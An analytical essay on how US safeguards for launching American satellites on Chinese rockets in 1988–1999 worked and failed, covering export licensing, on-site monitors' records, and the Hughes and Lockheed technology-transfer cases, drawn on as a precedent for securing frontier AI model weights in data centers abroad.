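# Satellite launch safeguards as a precedent for hosting frontier AI models abroad

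## Background: foreign launches, export licenses and AI models

Launch safeguards are the agreements, guards and licensing rules that let American satellites fly on foreign rockets while keeping American technology from the launch country. They took shape in 1988, when the Reagan administration agreed to license satellite launches from China, and the United States still has such agreements with other countries. American companies now want to run advanced AI models in data centers abroad, which raises a related problem because very valuable technology must operate on foreign premises, near people whose government might want it. The launch record is useful as a precedent largely because it covers more than three decades and includes some bad failures.

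### Why American satellites went to foreign rockets

On January 28, 1986, the space shuttle Challenger exploded shortly after launch. The government and the satellite companies had chosen the shuttle as their main launcher, and American industry was phasing out its expendable (single-use) rockets. Titan and Delta rockets failed the same year, according to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Report on Impacts to U.S. National Security of Advanced Satellite Technology Exports* (1999). The Atlas, which was similar to the Delta, stayed on the ground because of the Delta's problems, and Europe's Ariane also failed and did not fly again until September 1987 (van Fenema, *The international trade in launch services*, 1999). The shuttle returned in September 1988, but by then the government had decided it would carry no more commercial payloads.

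By 1988, operators of large communications satellites had American and European alternatives to Chinese rockets. Delta and Atlas were flying again by the end of 1986, and the firms that bid to supply two satellites to Aussat, the Australian operator, offered launches on Titan, Atlas and Ariane as well as the Long March, China's main family of rockets. The 1999 report of a House select committee under Representative Christopher Cox concluded that China was the only alternative, because Arianespace, which sells Ariane launches, had no spare room and American policy ruled out Soviet rockets. That conclusion is too strong for 1988. China's advantage was price. All four bidders offered the Long March, and by van Fenema's account it would save Aussat about $80 million, a fifth of the cost of the whole system. AsiaSat, a Hong Kong company with a Chinese state firm among its three owners, had a further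 reason to use it. Arianespace would not commit to a date and preferred to launch satellites in pairs, so AsiaSat would have had to wait on another customer's schedule.

Hughes Aircraft, the American company that built the satellites for both customers, needed export licenses to send them to China, and its application divided American satellite makers and rocket makers. State Department officials told Congress that satellite makers stood to earn more than $2.5 billion in exports over five years and that European rivals were close behind. A British and French team, the runner-up for the Aussat contract, had also offered to launch on the Long March. The officials also argued that China would enter the launch market regardless, so a license gave the United States a rare chance to set terms. General Dynamics and Martin Marietta, which made the Atlas and the Titan, replied that private firms could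 not compete with a government that set its prices to earn foreign currency. The administration saw China as a counterweight to the Soviet Union, which favored the satellite makers. In September 1988 President Reagan approved the licenses, on condition that China first sign agreements on pricing, liability for accidents and the protection of American technology. By May 1999 the United States had approved thirty-three launches in China.

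### A launch company that also built missiles

China Great Wall Industry Corporation, a state company, sold these launches. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence found that the company also produced missile technology for the Chinese army and for export, and that a sister company made the country's ballistic missiles.

China developed its satellite launch rockets from ballistic missiles. It put its first satellite into orbit in 1970 on a modified CSS-3 missile. For heavier loads, its engineers adapted the CSS-4, an intercontinental missile that carries a nuclear warhead and can reach the United States, into the Long March 2. The Cox committee found that the two had the same airframe structure, the same cluster of four engines in the first stage and the same engines in the second. Western scientists told the committee that several Long March models also flew with the CSS-4's guidance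 system. The same institutes designed missiles and rockets, and army personnel took part in launching both. As early as 1984, the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency described the Long March 2 as the "booster variant" of the CSS-4, according to *China*, a Congressional Research Service report updated until at least 2003.

According to CRS, the CIA compared space rockets with ballistic missiles in general under eleven headings. Six, including engines, propellants, airframes and stage-separation mechanisms, were the same for both. Four were similar enough to need judging case by case, and only the warhead was unique to missiles. John Pike of the Federation of American Scientists disagreed about the Chinese case. He pointed out that the Long March was longer than the CSS-4 missile, so it flexed more during ascent, and that it had a bulkier nose cone to make room for a satellite. Both differences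 put stresses on the rocket that the missile did not have to bear.

These two views can be reconciled, because the CIA was comparing components and Pike was describing how a particular vehicle behaves in flight. Better engines, or better testing and inspection habits, would carry over easily from rocket to missile, but a fix for a problem peculiar to a long rocket with a large nose might not. The overlap was also shrinking by the 1990s, at least in guidance, because the newer Long March 3B had a lighter system that shared almost no parts with the old one. The similarity between rocket and missile was therefore a good reason to treat any help with the rocket as possible help with the missile, but it did not prove that a given piece of advice had improved a missile.

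### The satellite and the know-how

A foreign launch puts at risk both the satellite, with its advanced components, and know-how that would improve the rocket carrying it. American agencies initially disagreed about which mattered more. In 1988 the CIA's assessment covered the loss of satellite technology and did not mention rockets, while the White House's science office worried about the rockets.

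Guarding the satellite is mostly a matter of doors, seals and guards. Alan Cooper of Cable & Wireless, a part owner of AsiaSat, told Congress that the satellite would stay in a locked building closed to Chinese staff, that it would be under seal whenever it left the building, and that the only work for Chinese personnel would be to operate the crane that lifted it onto the rocket. (van Fenema quotes this last promise and puts an exclamation mark after it.)

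Even if the promise was good, it covered only the hardware. A launch campaign includes the weeks a satellite spends at the launch site and the technical meetings beforehand, and the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence put the whole process at one to three years. In those meetings, engineers from both sides settle how the satellite will sit on the rocket. In principle they need only "form, fit and function" data about the interface, such as weight, dimensions, loads and power. In practice, experienced engineers discussing a shared problem could pass on a good deal that appeared in no drawing. After the first AsiaSat launch in 1990, a State Department document treated Hughes's procedures and approach to testing, "learned over decades of trial and error", as no less important than technical data. The Cox committee's technical expert said that China's engineers might have a textbook grasp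 of a problem but still have difficulty applying it to a particular rocket, and that contact with foreign engineers could help them do so.

The license the State Department gave Hughes in 1991 for the two Australian satellites addressed both risks. The House Select Committee, known as the Cox committee, reproduces the terms in its chapter on Hughes, *Satellite Launches in the PRC*. Hughes could ship the satellites if it kept to the agreement with China and to its own technology transfer control plan, a written plan for keeping controlled items and information from foreign staff. But it needed separate approval to give its Chinese counterparts any hardware or technical help that might assist them in designing, developing or improving a Long March rocket or a missile.

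That second rule is hardest to follow after a crash. The US Air Force's handbook for monitors, the Defense Department representatives who watch over foreign launch campaigns, warned that technology transfer is most likely then, because both sides want explanations and ask technical questions. A failure investigation, the inquiry into why a rocket or satellite was lost, also gives the satellite's maker a new incentive. Before the crash it only had to keep quiet, but if it plans to launch from the same place again, it now has a strong commercial reason to want the rocket fixed.

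### Two licensing systems

The United States controls exports of sensitive technology through two main sets of rules. The State Department's *International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR)* (2024), a notice on rockets and spacecraft, explains how they are divided. ITAR, which the State Department administers, covers military items on the US Munitions List and related assistance. The Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which the Commerce Department administers, cover goods and technology with both civil and military uses. They apply to anything that is neither on the Munitions List nor under another agency's exclusive authority.

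ITAR covers help that Americans give foreigners, which it calls a defense service, as well as objects and documents. Under *Defense service* in the eCFR (the government's continuously updated online edition of its regulations), this includes helping or training a foreign person, inside the United States or abroad, to design, make, test, repair or use a military item. Under the munitions list's entry for rockets, also in the eCFR, an American who helps a foreign person attach a satellite to a rocket, or work out why a rocket failed, performs a defense service regardless of who owns the rocket or the satellite or "whether technical data is used."

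An American engineer who reads a foreign launch company's crash report and points out a likely cause the report missed is providing a defense service, which needs the State Department's approval. This is true even if the engineer hands over no American documents and uses only textbook knowledge. Brown University's *Defense Services*, a guide for its faculty, warns that training or aiding a foreign military unit can also count, even if the teacher uses only published research.

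One launch can fall under both systems at once. When the government moved commercial communications satellites to the Commerce Department's list, it left out some services, which official slides by Kevin Wolf identify as helping a foreign launch provider attach the satellite and analyze a launch failure. The satellite can therefore be exported under the looser rules while this help stays under the stricter ones.

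### What an AI developer would place abroad

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models of its time. Developers train a model by using computers to process huge amounts of data and gradually adjust the model's internal numbers, called weights, to improve its answers. Running the finished model to answer requests is called inference. The weights are stored in a very large computer file, and anyone who copies that file and has enough suitable chips can run the model without paying for the training.

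Training methods are a separate asset, made up of the code, the recipes for choosing and preparing data, the settings, and the experience of people who have trained models and know what goes wrong. Someone who steals a model's weights gets only that model, but a rival who learns the methods, and has the chips and data to use them, can keep building new models without stealing anything more.

Hosting AI models abroad is a fairly close parallel to launching satellites abroad. Model weights, like a satellite, are kept in a particular place where someone can guard them, and training methods, like rocket engineering, depend partly on know-how that people carry with them. But the theft of weights is harder to notice than the theft of a satellite, because copying a file leaves the original in place and the owner may never learn of it.

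Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) gives several reasons developers build abroad. Large AI data centers often need gigawatts of electricity, and in parts of the United States a grid connection can take years. Some American counties have stopped approving new data centers. Other countries offer abundant energy, quick permits and subsidies. Investors in the Gulf, where President Trump announced agreements for AI data centers in May 2025, also have capital that developers want. Building near users shortens response times, which matters mainly for inference, while training can happen almost anywhere. The pressure to go abroad is weaker than it was after Challenger, since the United States still connects new sites to power faster than most countries do. Much of the attraction is better terms, as it was with the Long March.

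The host is the foreign government or company on whose territory or premises the asset sits. Most directly, it could obtain the model's weights, along with the training data and proprietary software that Brookings counts among a site's valuable contents. Covert access might let it watch how customers use the model or tamper with it. A host government could also act openly, since many governments, including allies, can legally compel companies to disclose data or change how they operate. Finally, a satellite spends only weeks at the launch site, but a data center stays for decades and is expensive to replace, so a host could threaten to disrupt it to gain leverage in a dispute unrelated to AI.

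Brookings treats hosting abroad as a settled fact and asks which assets and which kinds of computing can go to which countries, and on what conditions. Launch safeguards are one set of conditions the United States has already tried. In both cases the host has to work close to the asset, lifting a satellite onto a rocket or supplying power and cooling to racks of chips, and the owner wants the asset used there without the host learning from it.

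## How American satellites were guarded at Chinese launch sites, 1988–1998

The White House memorandum *Presidential Decision on access to Chinese Boosters* (September 14, 1988) records President Reagan's agreement to let Hughes send its satellites to China and lists safeguards against technology transfer as the first condition. China met that condition on December 17, when it signed the *Memorandum of Agreement on Satellite Technology Safeguards* with the United States, which applied only to the AsiaSat and Aussat satellites. On February 11, 1993, the two governments signed a renegotiated version with the same main terms, and it was still in force in 1998.

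On paper, China conceded nearly everything it could. But reports from American monitors over the next decade describe much looser protection in practice, and Americans committed most of the lapses they recorded.

### What China agreed to

The 1988 agreement covered the satellite, its kick motor (a small rocket that moves the satellite from its first orbit to a higher one), test equipment, spare parts and all related technical data, including drawings, photographs and software. It applied at Hughes's plant in El Segundo, California, on the flight to China and at the launch site. After launch, Americans had to pack up whatever remained and fly it home.

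Hughes could share public information and whatever its Chinese counterparts needed for their tasks under the contract. Of the data that the US government controlled, Hughes could release only the form, fit and function data on a fixed list of sixteen items, including the satellite's center of gravity, its radio frequencies and how it would separate from the rocket. Hughes needed written approval from the US government to release anything more. China promised not to pass the data to a third country, even by sending its own staff to help there.

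Another clause, on know-how, barred China from seeking and Hughes from giving any other help with the design, development, operation or repair of the satellite or the launch vehicle. The agreement thus covered both, though American agencies might disagree about which was the bigger worry.

At the launch site, Americans had to control access to the equipment and the data 24 hours a day. They had to be citizens or permanent residents with security training from the US government. Chinese staff could unload the aircraft and drive the truck that carried the satellite in its sealed container, but only under American supervision. Chinese staff could not enter the area where Americans tested the satellite unless an authorized American specifically let them in, and then a trained American had to stay with them. Chinese customs officers could read the cargo list but not open the cargo. If a launch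 failed, Chinese searchers had to hand over any pieces of the satellite they found without examining or photographing them.

The US government could oversee the technology transfer control plan that Hughes and China Great Wall had written into their contracts. It could inspect equipment and data without notice and use closed-circuit television to watch the rooms that held them. In return, Americans accepted the smaller obligation of doing nothing that would transfer Chinese rocket technology.

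The agreement's enforcement provisions were weak. If Washington found "clear evidence" that anyone had broken the agreement or the control plan, it could suspend or revoke the export license, but the agreement set no smaller penalty for violations such as a broken seal or a missing badge. The same paragraph also committed Washington to do its utmost to see the launches through. Diplomats handled disputes over what the text meant.

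### One satellite's journey to Xichang

Intelsat 708, a communications satellite built by the American company Loral, is a useful example of how these protections worked together because the on-site monitor kept a detailed log. Loral had a State Department license, so Defense Department monitors had to attend its engineers' technical meetings with the Chinese, which were under way by 1995. Loral also had to write a control plan and a security plan for the Defense Department to approve, hire private guards for the launch site and pay the monitors' expenses.

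The satellite arrived in early January 1996 at the Xichang launch center, which lies inside a Chinese army base. On January 5 the monitor, Captain Steven Prichard, noted that the security plan and the guards' instructions were not on hand. When they came, they lacked detail and were unsigned. Sensitive equipment had traveled without locks or seals, and documents in cardboard boxes. The aircraft had no cordon around it, and the ground guards did not know that it carried anything sensitive. For a whole afternoon Prichard was the only person keeping Chinese staff away from it.

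On January 14 he found a notebook of controlled documents in the corner of an airlock that Chinese workers used. Two days later he counted 23 unescorted Chinese nationals in the satellite area. Loral had too few guards, and the technicians who should have been escorting visitors were busy with other jobs. Some visitors had not returned their badges, so the guards did not know who was in the building.

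According to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence, Loral's campaign manager conceded in writing that serious breaches had occurred but said it was too late to correct everything with the launch three weeks away. Prichard tried to raise the matter with Air Force Space Command, which supplied the monitors, and with the Defense Technology Security Administration, the Pentagon office in charge of them. Eventually an official telephoned Loral, and Prichard then reported that security had "greatly improved." But on February 14 he logged a remark by Loral's program manager that security was "ninth on my list of priorities."

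The rocket crashed just after liftoff the next day, leaving Prichard to oversee the recovery of the wreckage alone.

### What other monitors wrote down

Hughes had done no better four years earlier with the first Aussat satellite. In February 1992 the monitor there, Lieutenant Colonel Allen Coates, found satellite diagrams left out, controlled documents missing, and a seal torn off the large doors of a processing building. He called an employee's uninventoried notebook the worst case so far. On February 11 Hughes staff asked him to show them their own security plan, and he concluded that nobody at the company had read it. Coates later told ABC News that he had once broken into a satellite building at a Chinese site as a test and got close enough to tap the security supervisor on the shoulder.

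During the launch campaign for Optus B3, another Hughes satellite, monitors found an open window on July 8, 1994. They could not tell how long it had been open but thought it might have been 21 days. On July 10 they found trucks unattended, the third time in that campaign that Americans had left equipment alone. In March 1998, during a launch campaign for Motorola's Iridium satellites, Chinese workers spent an hour and a half in an area where they had a five-minute job. The monitor also found that Motorola was using a Chinese national to set up its telephone, fax and data lines, including the secure ones.

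Monitors reported that some of the hired guards slept on duty, arrived drunk or made bus trips to town to visit prostitutes. In one building, guards moved a table out of a security camera's view to use as a bed, blocking the door. When a monitor telephoned to have it moved, a guard replied that he was "not in the furniture moving business," and the monitor had to walk over and deal with it himself.

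Some entries show the system working. During an Iridium meeting in August 1995, the monitor stepped out for a minute, and a Chinese engineer immediately asked how Motorola's solar arrays unfolded in orbit, since they had no push springs. Motorola's engineer said he didn't think he was allowed to answer. The exchange shows why a monitor was needed, but also that a well-briefed engineer could protect information without one. At another launch, a man applying for an access badge presented a business card identifying him as an intelligence officer, and the Americans kept him away from the satellite.

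### Who could watch the rocket

China also set limits on the monitors. From September 26 to 28, 1992, while the Swedish satellite FREJA was on a Long March 2C rocket awaiting launch, American monitors noticed Chinese technicians in the equipment bay just below the satellite. The technicians seemed to be working on the rocket's guidance equipment, but they could reach the underside of the satellite from there. Neither the monitors nor the satellite's buyer, the Swedish Space Corporation, had been told about the work, and it was not in the joint procedures. When a monitor tried to watch, the Chinese site commander stopped him.

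In the meetings that followed, Chinese officials argued that work on their own equipment was not a joint operation and so required no notice or monitoring. They considered the monitor overzealous, said China could be trusted near the satellite, and denied breaking the agreement. Sumner Benson, the policy director at the Defense Technology Security Administration, wrote to the State Department that the monitors could not rule out a technology leak because of the gap.

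The Chinese position had some merit, because some Long March rockets used a missile's guidance system, and an American officer watching that work might have learned something about Chinese weapons. China's official answer to the Cox report, *A Story With a Beginning, But No End* (July 1999), complained that tighter American monitoring had obliged China to watch its own rockets around the clock. But the 1988 text let Americans monitor the clean area around the satellite after it was on the rocket, and such a right is worth little if the host can suspend it whenever its own secrets are nearby.

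The problem came back in October 1997, at the launch of Apstar 2R, a satellite made by Loral. Chinese workers twice opened access doors in the fairing, the nose cone around the satellite, without telling the Americans first. This time it was Loral's manager who refused to send people up to watch. Loral considered the pad dangerous because the Chinese pressurized the rocket's tanks while people were working there. The Pentagon accepted the refusal on safety grounds, and the monitor set rules instead. No more than two workers could be at an open door, they could not have cameras, and they had to call the security desk first. None of them could reach in past the shoulder unless a monitor was present.

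### What a few hours with a satellite would reveal

The Pentagon had estimated how much Chinese specialists could learn from access to a satellite. Looking at it or photographing it, the most common breach, would only confirm public facts. With two hours of unrestricted access, they could get inside without leaving traces and learn nonpublic details about its main subsystems, including how the maker had designed and built them. After five or six hours they would learn less from each further hour, and after 24 hours there would be almost nothing left to learn.

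They would probably have looked for the maker's methods of temperature control, which a satellite's working life depends on, and for its encryption, materials and electrical protection. Even part numbers were useful, because China could use them to try to order the same components from the manufacturer.

The Chinese government ridiculed these figures, arguing that nobody could master a satellite in a few hours because it has tens of thousands of components and draws on many fields of knowledge. That is a fair objection to the 24-hour figure if learning about a satellite means being able to build one, but it is weaker against the two-hour figure, which concerns what a trained collector could record and take away. However, both estimates assume uninterrupted access, and the monitors' logs contain no confirmed case of it. The unescorted visits that monitors timed lasted between two minutes and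 an hour and a half. The open window in 1994 could have been more serious, but nobody knows whether anyone used it.

The Cox committee found no witness who could confirm that poor site security had led to an actual transfer of controlled technology, but it added that such transfers are hard to prove. David Tarbell, director of the Defense Technology Security Administration, acknowledged short periods of unescorted access but knew of no evidence that they had caused a transfer with a significant effect on national security. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence wrote that it would be surprised if China had not used the unmonitored meetings to collect technology. That is a reasonable guess, but the Senate committee gave no example of a theft from a launch site.

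In its reply, China claimed strict compliance. It said that Americans controlled 18 cameras at the launch site, four of them pointed at the satellite in the test building, and that about a third of the Americans working on each satellite were security staff. It also said that in roughly a hundred technical meetings, the American side had never accused China of breaking the agreement. The FREJA dispute makes that claim hard to accept, except perhaps as a statement about formal diplomacy. The reply also quoted Coates, who told his hosts after the Aussat launch attempt of March 1992 that China had fully observed the agreement and that no unauthorized transfer had occurred. His praise fits his log better than it first appears to, because Hughes committed nearly every lapse he recorded in that campaign.

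### Why the guarding fell short

The launch sites had too few monitors. In July 1993 the Secretary of the Air Force ordered that two to four be present at the launch site at all times, with one lead monitor staying for the whole campaign of five to eight weeks. The Air Force usually sent only one or two at a time. Some company representatives thought one was enough, since most of the technical discussion had taken place in earlier years. But on a normal day one person might have to sit in a meeting, watch a delivery and check the seals on a building a drive away, and one person could not do the job after a crash.

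The monitors also changed too often. As many as five served in turn during a single launch campaign. A new monitor did not know what the previous one had allowed the engineers to discuss, and on one launch a replacement reworked security arrangements that the first monitor had approved. Space Command drew the monitors from its ordinary staff and trained them for three days. A former official said some were chosen because they were between jobs or expendable.

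Poor monitoring was largely due to a lack of money. After the first AsiaSat launch in 1990, the Air Force unit that had supported it said it could not afford to do so again and proposed a permanent organization of 8 to 11 people. The Pentagon did not create one, and in 1991 the Deputy Secretary of Defense gave the job to the Air Force without extra staff or funds. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence could not confirm that anyone had ever set aside the $729,800 needed to monitor a modest schedule of launches for five years.

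The guards, meanwhile, worked for the satellite maker, which paid them, and on site they usually answered to its program manager, whose main job was to launch on time and within budget. A Loral security manager argued before the Intelsat 708 campaign that the program manager should not also run security. The company overruled him twice. Most manufacturers took 12 or 13 guards to China, but one Loral site supervisor agreed to nine after the program manager, who had noticed guards standing idle, asked him to save money. (He reported no problems as a result.)

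A monitor who saw a breach could ask the company to fix it and, if that failed, call Washington. In two campaigns monitors reported difficulty reaching anyone there, and in 1998 one learned that the entire office was traveling. Tarbell regarded his power to stop a launch as a significant sanction, but it was no use against small, repeated lapses, such as a file drawer left open for the third time. Officials at his agency told the Cox committee in 1998 that only two security matters raised by monitors had reached him in the previous thirteen months. Tarbell could not say whether his staff read the monitors' reports before Space Command put them in storage.

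### Three launches without monitors

Until the early 1990s the State Department licensed every satellite export and made monitoring a standard condition. American manufacturers complained that licensing was slow and opaque, and that no other country treated communications satellites as weapons. In 1990 Congress passed a bill to move licensing of these satellites to the Commerce Department. President Bush vetoed it for other reasons but ordered a review, and in 1992 his administration decided to transfer satellites that had none of nine militarily significant characteristics, such as certain antennas, encryption devices and propulsion systems. The Clinton administration put this into effect in July 1993, as State Department official John Holum explained in *The Adequacy of Commerce Department Satellite Export Controls* (Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs hearings, 1999).

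After the change, the agencies disagreed about whether launches still required monitors. Commerce could now license both a satellite and its form, fit and function data. The State and Defense Departments believed that the engineers' discussions would inevitably go beyond that data, which would require a State Department license and bring in the monitors. Jan Lodal, a senior Pentagon official, told the Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs that the Pentagon had expected every launch to need at least one such license. Commerce thought that its own license was enough and did not require monitors, and that it had no duty to tell the State Department what the exporter was doing.

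Hughes followed the Commerce view, and no monitors attended the technical meetings or launches for three of its satellites: Apstar 2 in January 1995, Apstar 1A in July 1996 and Chinasat 7 in August 1996. Lodal said the Pentagon knew of no transfer from these projects that had helped China's missiles or military satellites. That is weak reassurance, since nobody from the government was there to notice one. The rocket carrying Apstar 2 failed, and Hughes engineers helped China find the cause with no monitor present.

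Sanctions gave the industry a further reason to want Commerce in charge. In August 1993 the United States sanctioned China for missile-related exports to Pakistan, and by law the sanctions blocked the sale of items on the munitions list. Hughes lobbied hard for an exemption, and in November President Clinton decided that satellites under Commerce licenses could still be exported to China. Two years later an interagency group recommended keeping the most sensitive satellites under the State Department. Commerce took the matter to the President, and on November 5, 1996, he transferred the satellites still under State to Commerce.

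This second transfer came after the three unmonitored launches, so it did not cause them. It formally closed the monitoring gap, because the State and Defense Departments agreed to it only on the condition that Commerce send them every satellite application and that monitoring be a condition of every launch. William Reinsch, the Commerce official in charge of export controls, told the Senate that national security was fully protected and that both departments had approved every satellite license Commerce had issued. But a few weeks before the transfer, Tarbell had written that Commerce's role was to advocate for exporters and that its rules put the burden of persuasion on the Pentagon. Neither State nor Defense ever appealed a Commerce decision on a satellite, but Defense officials told the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence that the system discouraged them from appealing.

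The new safeguards were also weaker at the site than on paper. In 1997 monitors missed the fourth technical meeting for Chinastar 1, a Lockheed Martin satellite, because of a shortage of travel money. The buyer's Chinese engineers had spent two years in the New Jersey factory, where they watched the satellite's assembly and testing. In the spring of 1998 one monitor reported that some in the industry saw a Commerce license as "a license to steal." A company's security supervisor told him he was in China as a courtesy because the company had such a license. Congress took a similar view of the Commerce system, and licensing went back to the State Department on March 15, 1999, according to CRS.

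### The kick motor

Apart from the failure investigations, the best-documented leak in these years happened in technical meetings, with the approval of Pentagon monitors. In 1994 Martin Marietta, which soon became part of Lockheed Martin, was preparing AsiaSat 2 for launch on a Long March. The satellite would use a new Chinese solid-fuel kick motor that had failed in two of its five tests. When Martin Marietta's engineers learned of the failures, they offered to help China Great Wall. The monitors agreed, according to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence.

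The engineers found inconsistencies in the Chinese test data. They also pointed out that their counterparts did not appreciate how important it was to predict a motor's performance before testing it. With a prediction, engineers can see where the result differs and look for the reason. They recommended better test procedures and specified insulation for the motor. The committee knew of no later failures.

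None of this was form, fit and function data. Attaching a satellite to a kick motor requires the motor's dimensions and loads, not a review of how its makers test it. Missiles also use solid-fuel motors. Henry Sokolski, a former Pentagon official, told The Washington Times (2000) that the technology could help China aim several warheads from one missile at separate targets. The newspaper cited no evidence that China had used it this way.

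The State Department brought 30 charges against Lockheed Martin in April 2000. It alleged that Martin Marietta's specialists traveled to China in September 1994, analyzed the failures and wrote a 50-page assessment, which the company sent to the partly Chinese-owned AsiaSat before the Pentagon finished reviewing it. Boese (2000) reported in *Lockheed Martin Charged With Sharing Rocket Data With China* that Pentagon officials blacked out 45 of the 50 pages, and that the company then also gave the edited version to China Great Wall. Lockheed Martin replied that its licenses allowed what it had done and that the dispute was over how to interpret them. China Great Wall denied receiving any help with the motor.

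Lockheed Martin settled in June. It agreed to pay $8 million over four years and spend $5 million on its own controls, without admitting or denying guilt, according to Arms Control Today's *State and Lockheed Settle Export Control Dispute* (2000). It was the largest civil penalty under the arms export law until then.

The State Department also accused the company of failing to notify the government of its meetings in China, which seems to conflict with the Senate committee's finding that monitors had approved the offer. Both could be true if the monitors agreed to the offer and nobody told the licensing office. The Pentagon's monitors let the help go ahead, but its reviewers in Washington later judged nine-tenths of the written version unfit to send even to the customer.

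## Hughes and the rocket failures of 1992 and 1995

Two Long March 2E rockets carrying Hughes satellites exploded less than a minute after leaving Xichang. The first, on December 21, 1992, carried Optus B2, one of the Australian satellites whose export Reagan had approved. (Aussat had by then become Optus.) The second, on January 26, 1995, carried Apstar 2, built for a Hong Kong company under Chinese control. Hughes investigated both failures and blamed the same part of the rocket each time. The fullest account is the House Select Committee's *Optus B2, Apstar 2 Launch Failures*, a chapter of the Cox report that draws on sworn testimony from Hughes engineers and managers and on the company's letters.

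### A nose cone that collapsed

A rocket's fairing, or nose cone, protects the satellite from air pressure, heat, vibration and noise during the climb through the atmosphere, then splits along a seam to release the satellite. The seam has to be strong enough to hold during the ascent but weak enough to open on command. Large communications satellites make the design harder because they are often wider than the rocket beneath them, so the fairing bulges over the top stage, a shape called a hammerhead. As a hammerhead rocket nears the speed of sound, the airflow around the bulge becomes unstable and batters the structure, an effect called buffeting.

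The rocket carrying Optus B2 exploded in this phase, 48 seconds after liftoff and about 7,000 meters up. The first flame appeared at the top, so the satellite might have blown up. Hughes put 27 people on the inquiry under Donald Cromer, a vice president who had run the Air Force's space division as a lieutenant general. The team met Chinese officials on more than 20 days, at least 15 of them in China. At first each side examined its own hardware.

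In January 1993, while recovering at home from an accident, Hughes's chief technologist, Al Wittmann, concluded that the fairing had failed and crushed the satellite. Going over a colleague's calculations, he had realized that what Chinese engineers had told him about the fairing's structure and strength was not realistic. He suspected that a gap could open between the two halves of the nose during the ascent, letting air pressure force them apart, and that the rivets along the seam were too weak.

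### A license Hughes did not request

Under its 1991 license, Hughes could not give China any help that might improve a Long March rocket unless the State Department separately approved it. Lieutenant Colonel Allen Coates, the monitor who had recorded many lapses at the first Australian launch, attended the investigation meetings in Beijing from January 4 to 14, 1993. He recalled telling Hughes that it could not discuss changes to the fairing.

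In April, Donald Majors of Hughes's Washington office informally asked a State Department licensing official what the company would need. In a memo dated April 9, Majors wrote that an opinion on the fairing's deficiencies was probably technical data and, if so, needed a license. He reported that the chances of getting one were good if Hughes could show that the data would only make the satellite safer on its next launch, but that the department would almost certainly refuse if there was the slightest possibility that the data would help China's missiles. He suggested "an advance softening up process" for friends and opponents in the government. Senior managers met ten days later to discuss the problem. Peter Herron, who handled coordination with both governments, had prepared a slide that called it "unlikely that we could get" the license.

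Hughes never applied for approval. Stephen Cunningham, the physicist who led the investigation under Cromer, testified that he and his colleagues thought the real question was whether a commercial satellite's fairing had any relevance to missiles. He asked Coates, who promised to find out. It was a fair question, since China's deployed missiles had no fairings. But Hughes needed approval whatever the answer was, because the license prohibited unapproved help with Long March rockets as well as missiles.

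### "Now, go fix the fairing"

Hughes needed a better fairing because Optus was due a replacement satellite, Optus B3. Cunningham said the company believed nobody would insure the launch unless China modified the fairing. But the Chinese side refused to admit any fault in its rocket.

On May 12, 1993, after two days of talks in Beijing, Hughes and China Great Wall signed minutes that left the cause of the failure unsettled. Hughes accepted China Great Wall's finding that the rocket had no flaw, and China Great Wall accepted Hughes's finding that the satellite had none. John Perkins, who negotiated launch contracts for Hughes and signed the minutes, testified that it was politically impossible to write down that the fairing had failed. He summed up the unwritten message as "Now, go fix the fairing." The companies agreed to try to launch another Optus satellite by June 1994. Hughes said it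 was willing to buy more Long March launches, and China Great Wall said it would encourage its partners to buy Hughes satellites. The minutes also stated that both companies had strictly observed the technology agreement.

In June 1993, Wittmann wrote a paper on how to improve the fairing and asked for permission to share it with the Chinese. Herron refused to seek the government's approval unless Wittmann simplified it considerably. Herron and Cunningham then reduced it to a few slides, with proposals for a bracket or block to keep the two halves of the fairing from overlapping and for stronger rivets along the seam. Coates approved the transfer by signing a fax sheet dated June 25.

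Coates told the House Select Committee that he did not remember signing and doubted that he would have approved such material. He said he kept a file of his approvals, but it was not among the papers his agency gave the committee. Hughes did not answer the committee's written questions about the approvals. The signature is good evidence that Hughes asked someone for approval, but it could not replace a license, because a monitor could not expand what the State Department had approved. Cunningham conceded in his deposition that the suggested changes were modifications to the fairing, that modifications required a license and that Hughes had none.

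The Chinese were slow to act on the suggestions. When Hughes's chief executive, Steven Dorfman, urged the head of China's state aerospace company in July to consider them, Hughes's Beijing representative, Bansang Lee, reported that the Chinese suspected a trap, because any change to the fairing would look like an admission of fault. In September Lee recommended letting "our Chinese friends off the hook," since blaming the rocket would make it harder to insure Optus B3 and the next Hughes satellite China was due to launch. Cromer refused to launch without changes to the fairing. The two companies compromised again. China committed to modifying the fairing, and Hughes did not raise the subject when the companies briefed the insurers in London on September 30.

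### Optus B3

In October Herron, now managing the Optus B3 program, asked Lee how to get the changes made. He wrote that Hughes staff were not rocket experts and could not recommend improvements, and that the US government would probably not let them. He proposed reusing the June slides and presenting their contents as changes "requested" by Hughes as a customer. He did not submit any documents to the government on improving the fairing for Optus B3. Coates said that every transfer needed its own approval and that he would have refused this one.

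The Commerce Department had licensed the Optus B3 satellite, but help with the rocket still needed the State Department's approval. Hughes and Chinese engineers discussed the fairing in November 1993 and again on May 2, 1994. The Chinese proposed using 41 screws instead of 21 to hold the nose cap, and 23 instead of 12 to hold a cover strip. Steven Burke, a Hughes structural engineer, wrote a week later that these were "token changes." They strengthened joints that would not need strengthening if the dome were stiff enough, but did not make the dome stiffer. In early August Wittmann judged the changes adequate for this flight, and on August 28, 1994, the satellite reached orbit.

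### The same failure again

Apstar 2 was lost five months later, about 50 seconds into its flight. Instruments that Hughes had added to the satellite after the first failure gave its investigators better data, which helped them conclude that the fairing had broken up while the satellite was still intact. Both failures happened in winter, when high-altitude winds were strong and changed sharply with height. The rocket's three successful flights had avoided such winds. Herron wrote in May 1995 that the fairing worked "(just barely) when the winds are calm," which means that the success of Optus B3 had been weak evidence that the repair worked.

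Wittmann could see from photographs of the wreckage that China had altered the fairing since 1992, but not enough. According to the House Select Committee, China had added rivets but left out the structural reinforcement that Hughes recommended, because doing so would have amounted to admitting fault for the Optus B2 failure. Wittmann believed that his full set of changes would have saved Apstar 2. If he was right, the face-saving settlement of 1993 contributed to the loss of a satellite valued at $93 million on its export license.

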